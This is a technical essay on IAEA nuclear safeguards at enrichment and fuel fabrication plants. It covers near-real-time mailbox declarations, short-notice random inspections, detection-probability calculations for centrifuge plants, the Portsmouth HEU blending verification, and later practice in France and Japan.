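Even five surprise visits made a large lie about the total risky. Their chance of catching a single false cylinder looks poor, but one cylinder would hardly have affected the claim. Suppose the operator used 20 false cylinders, one after another, each declared to contain as much uranium-235 as st0298 and each connected for 66 hours. Together they would account for about 208 kg of uranium-235, or 8% of the total, and at least one would have been in the feed room for 24% of the experiment. The chance that all five visits would miss that time is 0.76 to the fifth power,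 or about 25%, so the inspectors would have had roughly a 75% chance of finding a false cylinder, provided that they measured every cylinder in the room.

The calculation also assumes that the operator couldn't replace the false cylinder while the inspectors were on their way in. The agreement gave inspectors access at all times, including nights, weekends and holidays. The two sides expected access to take about an hour from 7:30 to 16:00 on weekdays, and up to three hours at other times. The operator could disconnect a cylinder in that time, but the scale would record the sudden loss of weight, the change would trigger the cameras, and the inspectors could compare the time of the change with the time they arrived at the gate. In South Carolina, inspectors had no such record of what happened in the store during their first few hours on site.

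### A detector that couldn't stand the heat

Inspectors could have depended less on measuring individual cylinders if they had been able to measure the gas in the pipes, where all the HEU had to pass. Los Alamos National Laboratory supplied an instrument for this, and Kerr, Close and colleagues (1999), in *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, report how it performed. Inspectors clamped a detector to the outside of the pipe. It counted gamma rays from the uranium-235 in the gas, and also X-rays that a small cobalt source produced from all the uranium there. The enrichment came from the ratio of the two:

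enrichment = constant × (gamma rays from uranium-235 ÷ X-rays from all uranium)

The detector needed a good vacuum around it, but the pipes could be hotter than 85 °C. That heat made its aluminium cap give off gas, which spoiled the vacuum and blurred the measurements. The manufacturer repaired the detector in March 1998, then took it back in May and fitted a steel cap and more insulation. It returned to Portsmouth in July and was ready on the 11th, six days before the blending ended. It still didn't work as well as Kerr and colleagues wanted, and inspectors had to do without it on several visits.

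Some results were impossible. One measurement on the HEU pipe gave an enrichment of 611%, because the blurred detector had missed most of the X-rays. An IAEA inspector, Tamas Biro, suggested using the gamma rays alone and assuming that the gas pressure had stayed about the same. This gave more sensible values, although the highest was still 132%. The measurements on the LEU pipe were better, and the 24 usable ones averaged 7.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.7 percentage points, so the blended gas was well below the 20% limit for LEU.

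Calibration was another weakness, in addition to heat. To find the constant in the formula, Kerr and colleagues had to compare the detector's counts with the plant's declared enrichment, because they had no independent figure. If the operator had overstated the enrichment of all the HEU by the same proportion, the error would have gone into the constant and the results would still have agreed with the declarations. The instrument could therefore detect inconsistencies among the declarations, but it was much less useful for detecting an error common to all of them.

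As a substitute, the inspectors took gas samples from the LEU pipe near the blending point and sent them to Vienna, where a laboratory measured their enrichment with a mass spectrometer. The results agreed with the operator's declarations. The samples were better evidence because they didn't depend on the operator's figures, but they covered only the LEU. The inspectors still relied mainly on their visits to the feed room to check the HEU.

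### Who should type the entries

Each month the US government officially declared how much HEU the plant had blended, cylinder by cylinder, and the inspectors compared these figures with the mailbox declarations, the instrument readings and their own measurements. The blending ended on 17 July 1998, and inspectors returned in October to close out the experiment. The agency concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that the plant had blended down 3.7 tonnes of HEU, the amount the United States had declared.

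Aronson and Gordon report "numerous data-entry errors" in the mailbox entries, though they don't count them, and blame the demand for speed. Only production staff were on duty at all hours, so they made the entries while running the plant. The accountancy staff, who kept the nuclear material records, would probably have avoided the mistakes, but they couldn't have made entries around the clock. The agency chose prompt entries over accurate ones because late entries would have weakened the surprise visits.

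That was probably the right choice. Inspectors can investigate a wrong entry afterwards, but no later check can make up for an entry the operator made after learning of a visit.

The operator could not erase a mistaken entry. To correct one, the shift manager submitted a new entry with the date and time of the event in question. The inspectors' software then amended the history they worked from, while the mailbox kept both the original entry and the correction, each with its own time stamp. The software identified events by their times, so no two events could have the same time. If workers connected two cylinders in the same minute, the shift manager had to enter a time for one of them that was off by a minute.

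Inspectors could use these time stamps to see whether a correction had arrived before or after they did. A correction is easy to believe if the operator submitted it when no visit was expected, but it deserves closer scrutiny if it arrived an hour after the inspectors and explains a missing cylinder.

To settle the discrepancies, the agency and the operator used the plant's extensive operating records and logs. These were good for explaining how a mistake had happened, but a dishonest operator could have falsified them too. The scale readings and pictures were stronger evidence because they would show where and when the weight had actually changed, even if a shift manager typed the wrong station or hour. Without them, the agency would have had to rely on the operator's own records to explain errors in its other records.

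They resolved every discrepancy except those for one cylinder. At the end, the computer that the shift managers typed into broke down, so the operator couldn't declare the connections and disconnections of the last two cylinders. The mailbox still worked, but it accepted data only from a disk prepared on the broken computer. The scales and cameras ran on separate computers, so the breakdown needn't have affected them.

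Aronson and Gordon don't give the sizes of these three cylinders. If each held as much as st0298, they contained about 31 kg of uranium-235 in total. That is barely 1% of the total and makes little difference to a claim about 3.7 tonnes, but it is more than the 25 kg that counts as a significant quantity of HEU. Inspectors couldn't have left three such cylinders unexplained in a country without nuclear weapons, where they are looking for the material for a first bomb.

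The agency reduced the errors without slowing the entries down. Before the experiment began, the operator declared each cylinder's purity and enrichment, along with the table of residence times, and the inspectors' software filled these in automatically. The shift managers had to type only what changed from hour to hour, mainly the cylinder number, station, time and weights. The plant could also have copied the weights straight from the scales into the mailbox. That would have prevented typing errors, but the declared weights would then have come from the same instruments as the readings the inspectors checked them against, so the check would have missed a faulty scale.

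## How many inspections are enough: the calculation for a centrifuge plant

In South Carolina and Ohio, the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat depended on how many visits they happened to make. Planners of a permanent inspection regime have to start instead with a target chance of detection and calculate how many visits will meet it. Boyer and colleagues did this in 2006 for a plant that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. They extended Gordon and Sanborn's 1984 method to a kind of cheating that earlier mailbox schemes had not covered.

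The calculation used the IAEA's own goal of a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium (an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235).

### A plant of 1,000 tonnes a year

A gas centrifuge is a rapidly spinning tube filled with uranium hexafluoride. The spin pushes slightly more of the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so plants link many of them in cascades. Workers connect cylinders of natural uranium at feed stations. They fill other cylinders at withdrawal stations with the enriched product and with the depleted remainder, known as tails.

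Engineers rate such a plant by the "separative work" it can do in a year. Laughter, McCowan and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, define the separative work unit simply as the unit of separation done by an enrichment process. It reflects both how much uranium the plant handles and how far apart it drives the enrichments. The usual formula assigns every kilogram of uranium a value that depends on its enrichment x, written as a fraction:

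V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the total value of the feed. Since V is a pure number, separative work is measured in kilograms or tonnes, but it isn't the weight of any actual uranium.

The plant in the 2006 study can do 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. A follow-up with the same lead author, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, gives the flows through a plant of this size:

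| | Feed | Product | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.711% | 5% | 0.34% |
| Tonnes of uranium a year | 1,847 | 147 | 1,700 |
| Value per tonne, V(x) | 4.869 | 2.650 | 5.642 |
| Cylinders a year | 230 | 106 | 212 |
| Uranium-235 per cylinder | 57 kg | 69 kg | 27 kg |
| Whole cylinders needed for 75 kg | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The separative work is (147 × 2.650) + (1,700 × 5.642) − (1,847 × 4.869), or about 990 tonnes, which is close to the plant's rating. A product cylinder holds slightly less than a significant quantity, so a diverter would need to falsify two of the 106 cylinders to obtain one significant quantity.

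### Measuring enough of what is in the store

Suppose that inspectors arrive while some false items are on site. There are N items in the store, m of them are false, and the inspectors measure n. Any particular false item escapes measurement with probability 1 − n/N. If the false items escaped independently of each other, the chance of missing them all would be (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this equal to β, the chance of failure that the inspectors are willing to accept, and solving for n gives the agency's standard rule:

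n = N(1 − β^(1/m)), rounded up

Take 24 items, 4 of them false, and a goal of 50%. These are the numbers from the rough estimate for the South Carolina plant. Here β is 0.5 and its fourth root is 0.841, so n = 24 × 0.159 = 3.8, and the inspectors should measure four items. The exact chance that these four include at least one false item is

1 − (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 54%

Three measurements would give only 44%, so the rule has found the right number.

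The exact chance of detection is a little above 50%, partly because of the rounding and partly because the false items don't escape independently. Inspectors never measure the same item twice, so each false item that escapes leaves one fewer unmeasured place for the others. The rule therefore never gives too small a sample. It is exact for a single false item, and close when the false items are few compared with the items left unmeasured.

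The rule also assumes that measuring a false item always exposes it. The IAEA glossary distinguishes the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of recognising it, and equates the first with the detection probability only if measurement error is negligible. Assuming negligible error is reasonable for a product cylinder full of natural uranium but not for a cylinder missing 2% of its contents, so the agency splits its sample between quick gamma-ray measurements and a smaller number of more precise laboratory analyses.

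For the 1,000-tonne plant, the rule gives 68 feed cylinders, 32 product cylinders and 44 tails cylinders a year, or 144 in total.

### Arriving while the cylinder is there

Unlike the sample-size rule, Gordon and Sanborn's formula accounts for whether a false cylinder is in the store when inspectors visit. The formula simplifies the plant to one station for each type of cylinder. The product station fills 106 cylinders a year, so the filling time, T2, is 3.44 days per cylinder.

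The operator falsifies m cylinders in a row and keeps each in the store for the agreed residence time, T1. Workers finish the last one (m − 1)T2 days after the first, so the store holds at least one false cylinder for T1 + (m − 1)T2 days. An inspection lasts T3 days, and inspectors who arrive shortly before the first false cylinder may still be on site when it appears. The full span of arrival dates on which they could find a false cylinder is therefore T1 + (m − 1)T2 + T3 days.

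The rest of the formula turns this span into a fraction of the year and multiplies it by the number of inspections, r, and by PG, the chance that inspectors select a false cylinder if one is on site:

P = PG × r × (T2 / 365) × roundup[(T1 + (m − 1)T2 + T3) / T2]

P is the chance of detection, 365 days is the material balance period, and the rounding makes the span a whole multiple of the time it takes to fill a cylinder. Each type of cylinder has its own calculation.

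With 14 three-day inspections a year and a residence time of 14 days, the span for two false product cylinders is 14 + 3.44 + 3 = 20.4 days, or 5.9 filling times, which rounds up to 6. The formula then reduces to PG × 14 × 6/106, or 0.79 × PG. To reach 50%, the inspectors need a PG of at least 63%. Boyer and colleagues report that they mostly needed PG values between 60% and 80%. The store would hold about four product cylinders at a time, and measuring three would give at least a 75% chance of including a false one.

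Multiplying by the number of inspections is a shortcut that makes the result too optimistic. It adds the chances of the separate visits together, so it counts a diversion twice if two visits would both have caught it. That hardly matters when the total is a few per cent. At the 50% goal it matters a good deal. If the agency draws 14 dates independently, the chance is really

1 − (1 − 0.63 × 20.7/365)^14 ≈ 40%

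The agency could recover part of the difference by dividing the year into 14 periods of 26 days and drawing one date in each, since visits would then seldom overlap. But this would also help the operator, because if inspectors came on the second day of a period, the operator would know that no more would come for over three weeks. That is longer than the 17.4 days that two false cylinders need to be in the store.

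H. Nishimura, of Nuclear Fuel Industries in Japan, proposed a different formula in 2004. Suppose that the plant processes C cylinders a year and m of them are false. Then p = m/C is the chance that any one cylinder is false. On an average visit the inspectors find N = C × T1/365 cylinders in the store and measure n of them, so each cylinder they find has a chance of p × n/N of being both false and measured. Over r visits they find N × r cylinders, which gives

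P = 1 − (1 − p × n/N)^(N × r)

This version applies if inspectors always recognise a false cylinder when they measure it, as Boyer and colleagues assume. P is about 55% with 106 product cylinders, two of them false, a 14-day wait, and 14 visits with three measurements each.

Nishimura's formula doesn't count the same detection twice, but it treats false cylinders as if they appeared independently throughout the year. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the number of measurements per year. The residence time matters only because it limits how many cylinders are available to measure on each visit.

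A diverter would do better to keep the false cylinders together. Suppose the plant has several withdrawal stations and finishes both false cylinders on the same day. If each visit counts as a single moment, 14 visits on independent dates have only a 42% chance of finding them in the store, even if inspectors measure everything they see. Nishimura's formula gives 66% for the same effort.

Boyer and colleagues found it reassuring that the two methods gave similar results. The agreement shows that neither has a gross arithmetic error, but both methods assume a steady flow of cylinders and an operator who keeps to the residence time.

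### Visits against waiting time

The 2006 study compares four schedules meant to reach the 50% goal. The last two columns are calculated from the flows in the 2010 paper and the length of each inspection.

| Inspections a year | Residence time | Length of each inspection | Cylinders waiting at any time | Inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 48 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 30 | 30 |
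| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 21 | 42 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 17 | 36 |

In every row, the number of inspections multiplied by the residence time is between 192 and 200 days. So if the operator wants to halve the residence time, the agency has to carry out about twice as many inspections.

Boyer and colleagues favour 10 to 14 inspections. With only six, the plant would have to hold its cylinders for 32 days, which is probably longer than operators would tolerate. It also exceeds the nominal 30 days of the existing scheme, so operators would have no reason to switch. Eighteen inspections would be more than the agency would like. These are judgements about what each side would accept, and Boyer and colleagues do not estimate what a day's storage or an inspection costs.

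The existing scheme had 11 scheduled interim inspections and one annual inventory verification. Inspectors also made 6 to 10 unannounced visits to the cascade halls, so they could go to a plant 17 to 21 times a year. The proposal replaces the 11 interim inspections with 14 random ones and combines the cascade-hall visits with them, for a total of 15 trips including the inventory verification.

Boyer and colleagues expect this to take "equivalent or not much more" inspection effort, presumably because 14 inspections replace 11 and their schedules need more gamma-ray measurements. The number of laboratory samples, which cost more and take longer than gamma-ray measurements, stays about the same. The operator gains most, since the waiting time falls from 30 days to 14. Inspectors had sometimes made extra visits so that a plant could ship LEU on time, and a shorter wait might make those visits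 unnecessary.

A real plant would not run as evenly as the formula assumes. Cylinders arrive and leave in batches, customers change their orders, and the fuel plant in South Carolina often failed to keep assemblies for the planned time. Suppose the centrifuge plant has agreed to hold cylinders for 14 days but can release urgent product after four. The span for two false cylinders falls from 20.4 days to 10.4, and the chance of detection, with the same 14 visits and a PG of 63%, falls from 49% to 25% before rounding. Gordon and Sanborn's formula would give 33% instead of 25%, because it rounds 3.03 filling times up to 4. The formula is therefore least reliable when cylinders leave early.

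Planners could use the plant's actual schedule, as the 1994 Brookhaven study of variable flows did for fuel plants. The cautious choice, though, is to assume that false cylinders stay for the shortest time the operator can arrange without having to explain it.

### Two hours to reach the cascade halls

Inspectors who check only cylinders could miss an operator rearranging the centrifuges to make HEU, a much more serious violation. The agency aims to detect this with "high confidence" rather than a 50% chance. To look for it, inspectors have to see the cascades, but centrifuge companies closely guard the design of their machines.

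The Hexapartite project's compromise was limited-frequency unannounced access. Operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request, either during an announced inspection or on a random date. For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes, the project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year. According to the IAEA glossary, the arrangement applies to plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. Inspectors can look around, measure radiation, sample the uranium, check seals and wipe surfaces to collect particles for analysis.

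The two-hour limit is short enough to be useful because rebuilding the pipework between centrifuges would presumably take much longer. Inspectors also don't have to arrive while HEU is being produced, because the wipes can pick up particles that remain on surfaces after the operator has put everything back.

Particle sampling doesn't help detect extra LEU, because particles from undeclared 5% uranium look the same as particles from the declared product. Most of the other evidence leaves the plant with the cylinders.

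### Uranium that appears in no record

The plant's books will still balance if the operator connects undeclared feed, collects the undeclared product and tails, and records none of it. Boyer and colleagues write that inspectors could not detect this, even though they visited 17 to 21 times a year.

Their solution is to have the operator declare what is connected to the plant as well as what is in the store. For each cylinder, the operator would send the mailbox much the same details as at Portsmouth, including the station number and when the cylinder was connected and disconnected, again in near real time.

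This lets inspectors detect omissions. If the mailbox lists nothing at station 7, the operator has in effect declared the station empty. An inspector who finds a cylinder there has found a false declaration without needing to measure anything.

The number of visits now depends on how long undeclared cylinders stay connected. Call this T days. The operator knows that inspectors will be present for the annual inventory, which takes about 14 days, and will avoid that time. This leaves T0 = 351 days. One visit on a random day misses the violation with probability 1 − T/T0, and r independent visits all miss it with that probability raised to the power r. So the chance of detection is

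P = 1 − (1 − T/T0)^r

In the study's example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20% and uses the hidden capacity for undeclared production. The hidden capacity produces 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day, so making 75 kg takes 18.4 days, which the study rounds up to 19. With 13 visits, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 19/351)^13, or about 51%, compared with just under 49% for 12 visits.

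This is why the study settles on 14 inspections, though 10 would do for checking the declared cylinders. But the answer depends heavily on the 20%. Repeating the calculation for other shares of the plant's capacity gives:

| Share of capacity misused | Days to make 75 kg | Visits for a 50% chance | Visits for a 90% chance | Chance of detection with 14 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 7 | 21 | 79% |
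| 20% | 19 | 13 | 42 | 54% |
| 40% | 10 | 24 | 80 | 33% |
| 100% | 4 | 61 | 201 | 15% |

Detecting a faster violation takes more inspections because inspectors have fewer days to catch it. The operator makes the same 75 kg in every row, but at 40% of capacity the undeclared cylinders are connected for only 10 days, and most random inspection dates fall outside that period. Holding cylinders in the store longer wouldn't help, because the operator has no reason to leave undeclared ones where inspectors will see them.

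There are limits to how fast an operator can complete a violation. Boyer and colleagues think it unlikely that an operator would devote a whole plant to undeclared production. Customers still expect their fuel, and a plant that could do 40% more work than its design information suggests would be hard to explain. But the operator, not the agency, chooses the speed, so a schedule designed for a 19-day violation gives the operator a reason to finish in ten days.

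The formula also assumes that the operator learns nothing from earlier visits, which would be false if the annual number were fixed. If the operator knows that there will be 13 random visits, it can wait for the thirteenth and start the next day. On average about 25 days would be left in the year, and in 48% to 49% of years there would be at least the 19 days it needs. In the other years it could do nothing, so it would never risk meeting a random inspection.

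The agency could avoid this problem by fixing the average number of visits per year instead of the exact number. Each available day would have a 13 in 351 chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits. The chance of catching a 19-day violation would still be about 51%, and the operator could not use recent visits to predict whether inspectors would come the next day. Some years would have 9 visits and others 17, which would make travel and staffing harder to plan.

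### Is an even chance good enough?

The case for a goal of only 50% is that a state caught diverting nuclear material faces serious consequences, and it takes that risk again with each attempt. If it tried to divert one significant quantity a year for three years, with a 50% chance of detection each year, its chance of escaping detection would be one in eight. The LEU would also need further enrichment for use in a weapon, which gives the agency other chances to detect the diversion.

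The main argument for a 50% detection probability is that a higher one requires many more measurements and visits. The agency commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. For the declared cylinders at the 1,000-tonne plant, its sample-size rule gives 53, 144 and 345 measurements a year, respectively. Detecting undeclared production at 20% of capacity takes about 4, 13 and 42 random visits a year, and 42 is too many to count as intermittent inspection.

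Inspectors may be able to accept less than 50% where they have other evidence. The 2010 paper by Boyer and colleagues uses 20% for states in which the agency has concluded, using wider access under an additional protocol, that there are no undeclared nuclear activities. The reasoning is that LEU diverted from a declared plant is less useful if the state has no hidden plant to enrich it further. But the paper warns that relaxing the goal for LEU may be unwise unless inspectors are sure that the declared plant isn't secretly making HEU.

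### What cameras do during the notice period

All of these calculations assume that inspectors who visit on the right day will find the evidence. But an operator with two hours' warning could disconnect an undeclared cylinder and move it elsewhere. If this always worked, the chance of detection would be zero however often inspectors came.

Boyer and colleagues want cameras on the feed and withdrawal stations. The agency could switch them on when it announces an inspection, and they would record anyone removing a cylinder before the inspectors reached the stations. Since the cameras would run for only a few hours per inspection, they would reveal little about the plant's normal work.

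The agency can make up for imperfect cameras with more visits. Suppose that inspectors who arrive during the violation discover it with probability c, either because the cylinder is still there or because the cameras recorded its removal. Then T/T0 in the formula becomes c × T/T0. For the 19-day violation, the agency needs 13 visits if c is 100%, 16 if it is 80%, and 26 if it is 50%.

The cameras could instead run all the time, as they did in Ohio. Inspectors could compare the number of connected cylinders with the mailbox declarations for every day of the year, and look for unusual maintenance that might conceal another way of feeding the plant. This would detect many short violations that random visits would miss. Inspectors would still have to visit to measure the cylinders' contents.

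### Where the calculation stops working

The problem is much harder at larger plants. A 9,000-tonne plant could use about 2.2% of its capacity to match the entire output of the undeclared operation in the 2006 example. With 20% of its capacity, it could make a significant quantity of undeclared LEU in just over two days.

The larger plant's bookkeeping would also be less informative. The 2010 *Analysis* estimates that ordinary measurement error gives the annual balance a standard deviation of 26 kg of uranium-235 at the 1,000-tonne plant and 236 kg at the 9,000-tonne one. A loss of 75 kg would be fairly easy to detect at the small plant but would fall well within the measurement error at the large one.

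HEU production could also be fast. According to *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010), unannounced inspections are workable against it only if a significant quantity takes 20 to 30 days to make, which is likely only at small plants. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider one 500-tonne unit of a 4,000-tonne plant. Under their model's assumptions, the unit, suitably reconfigured, could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable material a month, or one in less than two days. Random visits alone cannot provide timely warning of that. In a 2017 journal article with the same title, Walker and Goldston recommend instruments that work without an inspector present and send their data out of the plant, so that the agency can follow up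 quickly.

One large plant, Georges Besse II in Pierrelatte, France, has moved some way in this direction. It originally had monthly inspections, and the operator had to keep all incoming and outgoing cylinders until inspectors could check them. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes a different approach, which the IAEA has used there since November 2020. The plant's own scales weigh the cylinders at the stations, and a server under the inspectors' control receives the readings every ten minutes. Software combines these with enrichment measurements to check whether the uranium going into the process matches the uranium coming out.

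This removes much of the guesswork about when to visit. An undeclared feed cylinder would lose weight as it emptied, and the flows would no longer balance. Vial and colleagues point out that a mailbox and an unannounced visit, by contrast, let inspectors confirm only that the right number of cylinders is connected at that moment, because hexafluoride cylinders don't have unique identities. An operator might therefore connect an undeclared cylinder at a station that the mailbox lists as occupied.

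The French plant no longer has to hold its cylinders for inspectors, and the IAEA has cut its person-days of inspection there by 60%. The IAEA still makes unannounced visits, partly to check that the data are genuine, since they come from the operator's equipment. Inspectors compare the occupied feed stations with the records and take gas samples from the pipes. Total inspection effort has fallen by less than 60%, because Euratom has kept its own effort unchanged and its inspectors maintain the computer system the IAEA relies on.

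## Routine use at fuel fabrication plants

Short-notice random inspections have become routine at uranium fuel fabrication plants, though they are no longer enough for the largest enrichment plants. In its 2014 *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities*, the IAEA reports that it uses them extensively at fuel fabrication plants to verify what arrives and what leaves. By 2017 the IAEA was describing them as the typical way to check incoming material at plants that work with depleted, natural or low-enriched uranium.

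### Japan from 2005

Japan receives more IAEA verification in the field than any other country, so it had a lot to gain from a method that needed fewer visits. *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, describes the gradual change. In 1999 Japan accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access. In June 2004 the agency reported that it had found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear activities anywhere in the country during 2003. That September it began to apply "integrated safeguards", starting with reactors and spent fuel stores. It extended them to the uranium fuel plants in 2005 and to every nuclear site in the country by January 2011.

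Under integrated safeguards, the agency plans inspections under its older and newer rights together, instead of adding the new checks to the old. Once it is satisfied that a state has no hidden enrichment plant, it can visit the state's fuel plants less often, as long as the operators can't predict the visits. Random inspections were a supplement in the 1972 model agreement, but they are now one of the main ways to check the flow through a plant between annual stocktakings, which are still scheduled.

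Japan rehearsed the inspections before it introduced them. Its LEU fuel plants and plutonium-handling facilities now supply mailbox data to support short-notice inspections. The regulator doesn't separately date the first mailbox entries, so they may have started before or after 2005.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority says integrated safeguards have reduced the IAEA's inspection effort, especially at fuel plants and ordinary power reactors, but gives no figure. Any saving after the 2011 Fukushima accident would also be hard to interpret, because most Japanese nuclear facilities stood idle during new safety reviews, and an idle fuel plant has little material flow to check.

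The measured inspection effort would also depend on the choice of unit. The IAEA counts a "person-day of inspection" whenever one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. A separate measure, calendar-days in the field, includes travel and rest. A three-hour surprise visit counts as one person-day whether the inspector comes from the next town or from Vienna, but the trip from Vienna takes several calendar-days. The agency has had an office in Tokyo since 1984, so short visits presumably take fewer calendar-days in Japan than in most countries.

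### What counts as a mailbox declaration

In its current glossary, the IAEA defines a mailbox declaration as information on plant operations that the operator submits in near real time to a secure electronic mailbox. The agency, the national authority and the operator agree on the contents for each plant. A fuel plant might report its receipts, material in process, finished product and shipments every day. The state doesn't need an additional protocol, so it can use the scheme without integrated safeguards.

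These entries supplement the state's official accounts, which are far too slow for short-notice inspections. A state can report a change in its inventory up to 30 days after the end of the month in which it occurred. If a fuel plant receives a cylinder on 1 March, the state may not send the official report until 30 April, long after the plant has turned the contents into fuel.

The glossary describes short-notice random inspections as a way to provide "100% verification coverage" of transfers within a country. This means that all the material has a chance of selection, as the IAEA puts it in its guidance for plant designers, not that inspectors measure all of it.

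The agency also uses these inspections against "borrowing". Suppose one fuel plant is missing ten assemblies and a second plant makes the same type. If inspectors visit the plants a week apart, the second could lend ten assemblies to the first and get them back before its own inspection. The traditional answer is to inspect both plants at once, which takes two teams. According to the glossary, short-notice random inspections can replace simultaneous visits at fuel plants. The lender doesn't know when the borrower will need the assemblies, and both plants have already declared what they hold. However, the notice has to be shorter than the drive between the plants, or the borrower can send a lorry for the assemblies when the warning comes.

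### Email in place of the aluminium box

The arrangements in the 2014 guide differ from those in the South Carolina trial in several ways:

| | Columbia, 1993 | Usual practice in the 2014 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Sealed desktop computer, with a faxed copy | Secure electronic mailbox |
| Declarations | Every working day | Normally every day |
| Planned holding time | Seven days, later four | One to three working days |
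| Notice | None | Typically less than 48 or 24 hours |
| Items | Hexafluoride cylinders and finished assemblies | Cylinders, uranium dioxide powder, and finished assemblies or rods |

The IAEA now uses encryption, time stamps and digital signatures in place of the sealed box. Encryption keeps commercial information private. A digital signature is a code that the operator computes from the entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry came from that operator and that nobody has altered it since. A plant can still put paper printouts in a locked box, but the agency prefers to avoid this. Telephone and fax serve as a backup when the network is down.

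A signature doesn't prove when the operator wrote the entry, because the operator can sign a new version at any time. In Columbia, a clock inside the sealed computer recorded when each entry arrived. With email, the best evidence is the time the message reaches the agency, so its route matters. The guide allows the operator to send the message directly to the agency, through the national authority, or to both at once.

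The route through the national authority is the weakest of these. Safeguards exist to check on states, and a state that wanted to divert material could have its authority hold each day's entries until it knew whether inspectors were coming. If they were, the operator could sign a truthful entry to replace the false one. In Japan, a government office supplies the mailbox data to the agency. This is no reason to suspect Japan, and the office may well pass the data on immediately. But until the agency receives an entry, the state under inspection could still have it replaced. Sending each entry to the authority and the agency at the same time would prevent this at almost no cost.

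### An ordinary week and a visit

The agency's guidance and the Japanese arrangements together show fairly well how the routine works. For example, a hypothetical plant in Japan has agreed to hold items for three working days.

On Monday morning a lorry delivers four cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. Staff check their numbers and weights against the supplier's figures and put them in a separate part of the store. By the end of the day the operator declares the cylinders and the day's finished assemblies and shipments. The operator also updates the production schedule and shipping dates in the mailbox so that the IAEA knows what the plant should be doing. Workers must not heat the cylinders until Thursday. Assemblies finished and declared on Tuesday must stay until Friday.

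On Tuesday the agency notifies the national authority by fax or email, and the authority acknowledges the notice and alerts the plant. The authority also arranges for Japanese inspectors to attend. Nearly all of them come from the Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation with about 160 staff in Tokyo, Tokai and Rokkasho. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, nuclear safety inspectors from its regional offices sometimes fill in at short-notice inspections.

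The IAEA inspectors arrive on Wednesday. They may already have read the mailbox data and prepared a sampling plan. The operator gives them an itemised inventory and a map of where each item is, and points out any changes that aren't yet in the plant's books. Some accounting systems update overnight, so the books can be a day old. In Columbia the mailbox was usually a day behind the plant, but an electronic mailbox that is updated promptly may be more current than the plant's accounts.

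The inspectors tell the operator which items they have chosen only at this point. They count and identify items, weigh some of them, and measure others with gamma-ray or neutron detectors. They may also take small samples of powder for laboratory analysis. The Japanese inspectors take their own samples in parallel, and the foundation analyses them at Tokai. The inspectors also look into any difference between the plant's weight for a cylinder and the supplier's.

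The layout of the plant affects how long an inspection takes. Inspectors in Columbia couldn't reach some items in the store. The IAEA now advises designers to leave enough space and light between assemblies, place identification numbers where someone on the ground can read them, and provide ladders or lifts. It also recommends a measurement area away from welding equipment and passing uranium, both of which can disturb the detectors. Without such an area, the plant may have to stop moving material while the inspectors work.

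### When the notice is as long as the wait

Since the trial, holding times have become shorter and inspectors have started to give some notice. Both changes make the scheme easier for plant operators, but together they could defeat it.

Suppose a plant gets 24 hours' notice of an inspection and must hold finished assemblies for one working day. If an operator with dummy assemblies ready sees that no notification has arrived, it knows that no inspector can come for the next 24 hours. It can then declare the dummies as ordinary fuel, hold them for the required day and ship them with no risk of inspection, however many random inspections the agency makes in a year.

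A longer hold restores some risk of detection, but only for the part of the hold that exceeds the notice period. The table shows the chance that at least one visit finds a group of dummies that the operator declares when no notice is outstanding and ships as soon as the agreement allows. The calculation assumes 12 random visits in a year of 250 working days, treats each visit as a single moment, and assumes that inspectors recognise any dummy in the store.

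| Holding time | No notice | One working day's notice | Two working days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Two working days | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| Three working days | 13% | 9% | 5% |

The IAEA gives typical ranges, so there may be no plant that combines the longest notice with the shortest hold. But the notice and holding periods have to be negotiated together. A plant that needs to ship quickly should accept inspections without notice, and one that needs time to prepare for inspectors should hold its products longer.

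The production schedule gives some further protection. Genuine assemblies often wait for weeks before shipping, as in Columbia. If the operator has declared a shipping date three weeks away and the assembly leaves the next day, the agency can ask why. A dishonest operator would therefore have to plan its dummies as part of an urgent order from the start.

The IAEA is also in a stronger position to object to late filing than it was during a voluntary trial. It lists "a significant departure from the agreed recording and reporting system" among its examples of possible anomalies, meaning conditions that might result from diversion or that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. One late entry would hardly qualify, but an operator that regularly filed late could expect the agency to ask why.

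### Fewer visits, but always on call

Random inspections require a plant to have escorts and radiation protection staff available on every possible inspection day, rather than only on scheduled days. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority points out that the national authority has the same problem. In some countries the law makes this harder by requiring a representative of the authority to attend every inspection, so inspectors have to wait at the gate if the nearest representative is hours away.

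The IAEA reports that several states have changed their laws to allow unannounced inspections at certain plants. One solution is to let someone at the plant act for the authority until its own representative arrives. The inspectors then hand their notification to the operator at the gate and enter under a procedure the authority has already approved. The agency advises plants to test this procedure before relying on it and to practise it from time to time, because staff can forget it if they seldom use it.

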